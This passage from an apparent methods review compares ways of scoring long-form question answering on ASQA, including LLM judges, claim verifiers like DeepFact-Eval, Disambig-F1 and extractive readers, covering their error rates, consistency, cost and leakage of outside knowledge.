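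| Judging model and dataset | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Effect on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, QAMPARI | 28% | 4% | +24 |
| Gemini, RoMQA | 28% | 2% | +26 |
| Gemini, ExpertQA | 28% | 10% | +18 |
| Qwen, QAMPARI | 6% | 8% | −2 |
| Qwen, RoMQA | 10% | 8% | +2 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 14% | 16% | −2 |

Switching from Gemini to Qwen would thus lower the measured recall by 20 points or more for the same answers. The effect on a whole dataset would be smaller, because these were cases on which the methods tended to disagree. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should make fewer errors. But one of Gemini's typical mistakes, accepting a general statement when the reference required a specific year, would be serious on ASQA.

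Checking a model's claims against outside sources is harder. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several verifiers on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE mostly rely on short search results, while the researchers' own system, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
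|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | negligible |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3 32B | 72.5% | not given |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at once | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | not given |

About 60% of the claims were true, so the first three verifiers did no better than a program that accepts every claim. Unlike such a program, they erred by rejecting true claims. SAFE recognized only 41% of the supported claims, because it tends to reject a claim when no search result states it directly. The claims were specialized and combined several sources, so the same tools should do better on the names and dates in ASQA.

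DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated. Experts revised the benchmark's labels over three rounds after seeing verdicts and evidence from AI verifiers, and two of those rounds used DeepFact-Eval itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to a verifier's style. They had good reason to revise the labels, though. Working alone, experts with PhD-level knowledge of the subject were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. After three rounds of reviewing AI verdicts, they reached 90.9%. So when a strong judge disagrees with a human label on a difficult claim, the label may be wrong.

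Choosing the better of two answers is a different task, and success at it is weak evidence that a model can judge factual accuracy. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared three language models' choices between long answers with people's choices. The models agreed with people 68% to 69% of the time, about as often as a simple statistical model that used nine features of the text. Factuality had little weight in the statistical model, while coherence and completeness had a lot. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A in 15.3% of the tests that could reveal such a cycle.

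### When the same answers get different scores

An LLM judge can also give the same answer a different verdict when it grades it again. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) tested a chatbot memory system on 500 questions about long chat histories. Chanhnourack makes the system, so the report isn't independent, but most of its findings on judging don't favor the system. When GPT-4o graded the same 500 answers a second time, it changed three verdicts, and the number of answers marked correct fell from 479 to 478.

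Changing the judge mattered more. GPT-4o scored Claude Opus above GPT-6.1 Sol, 479 to 474, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it below, 469 to 471. The reversal came from 30 questions where the right response was to decline to answer, because the judges differed on whether some of Opus's responses counted as declining. A leaderboard would have ranked the two systems in either case, although both differences were too small to establish a winner.

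When a language model answers questions from a text, as in ProxyQA, the score also depends on which model is used. Chanhnourack gave the same retrieved text to several models, and they answered between 93 and 479 of the 500 questions correctly. The four strongest were within 14 answers of each other. The models had different tools and settings, and the texts were much longer than a paragraph, so the range overstates the likely effect of model choice on ASQA. A ProxyQA score should still be reported with the name of the answering model.

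### What papers now report

Disambig-F1 is still in use. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported it for ASQA alongside exact match and ROUGE-L, though they treated exact match as the main measure in their comparison across datasets. Their results show how much the choice can matter. Among systems built on Llama 2 13B, two earlier methods came out in opposite orders:

| System | Exact match | Disambig-F1 | Average words |
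|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RAG | 39.9 | 24.0 | 83.7 |
| Self-RAG | 37.5 | 27.5 | 69.9 |

Open-RAG's longer answers may contain more chance matches, or more distractors for the reading-comprehension model. Without human judgments, we can't tell which ranking is right.

Other papers score correctness without a reading-comprehension model. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to cite documents from memory. Following ALCE, they report exact-match recall on ASQA and claim recall on ELI5. They use GPT-4.1 to grade the answers on two datasets of shorter questions.

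### Cost, repeatability and outside knowledge

The methods differ in practical ways too:

| Method | What it needs | Will the score stay the same? | Can outside knowledge affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STR-EM | A short script | Yes | No |
| Disambig-F1 | A small reader | Yes, with the same reader and settings | Hardly |
| Claim recall | An 11-billion-parameter model | Yes, with the same claims and model | Somewhat |
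| ProxyQA, nuggets, LongRecall | A large language model | Only if the model stays available, and not always then | Yes |
| FActScore and successors | A large language model and a source or search engine | Least likely if it searches the live web | Yes |

LongRecall takes 3.5 to 5 seconds per example, so scoring ASQA's 948 development questions would take about 55 to 80 minutes. Checking claims is much more expensive. If each answer contained five claims, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would cost about $5,500 for the same set, or about $1,000 if it checked ten claims at a time.

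Companies also withdraw their models. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down the version of InstructGPT that generated ALCE's claims, so nobody can use it to generate claims for new questions. An open model avoids this problem if the evaluator keeps a copy and records the prompt and settings.

The effect of outside knowledge is harder to see. If an answer never mentions Louis-Philippe, a large model can still name him when the evaluator asks who took the throne in 1830. Similarly, a judge with a list of facts may credit an answer for a missing fact because it learned that fact in training. One remedy is to use facts that no model could have learned, such as those in RepliQA, a dataset used in *Cite Pretrain* that consists of questions about invented documents. Another is to replace the answer with an unrelated text and count how many questions the model still gets right.

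### Where a small fixed reader still has an advantage

An extractive reader would pass that second test almost automatically, because it can only copy from the text it gets. This can outweigh its many missed answers. In the simple error model used earlier, *s* is the share of correct facts that get credit, *f* is the share of other facts that get credit, and the expected gap between two systems is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. For the reader in the ASQA study, the rough estimates were 0.82 and 0.006, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8. Suppose a large model read much better, recognizing 98% of the facts in a text, but supplied 30% of the missing ones from memory. The same gap would then appear as less than 7 points.

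The advantage disappears if the large model answers only from the text. With *f* at 0.05, it would show more than 9 of the 10 points. A prompt that requires a quotation for every answer should help, and a script can check that each quotation appears in the text.

A small reader also remains useful for repeating old experiments, because an evaluator can use the same reader and settings to score a new system on the scale that ASQA used in 2022. Scores from a hosted judge are not guaranteed to stay comparable over time. The reader's output is also easy to inspect, since each reply is a span that a person can find in the answer.

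Extracting a short reply before computing token F1 also has some value. Chanhnourack used token F1 on LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations. A memory system appeared to improve one model's score by 2.02 points on full responses, but the difference was −0.04 on the final answer line alone. An extractive reader does a similar step on text that has no marked answer line, although it may pick the wrong span.
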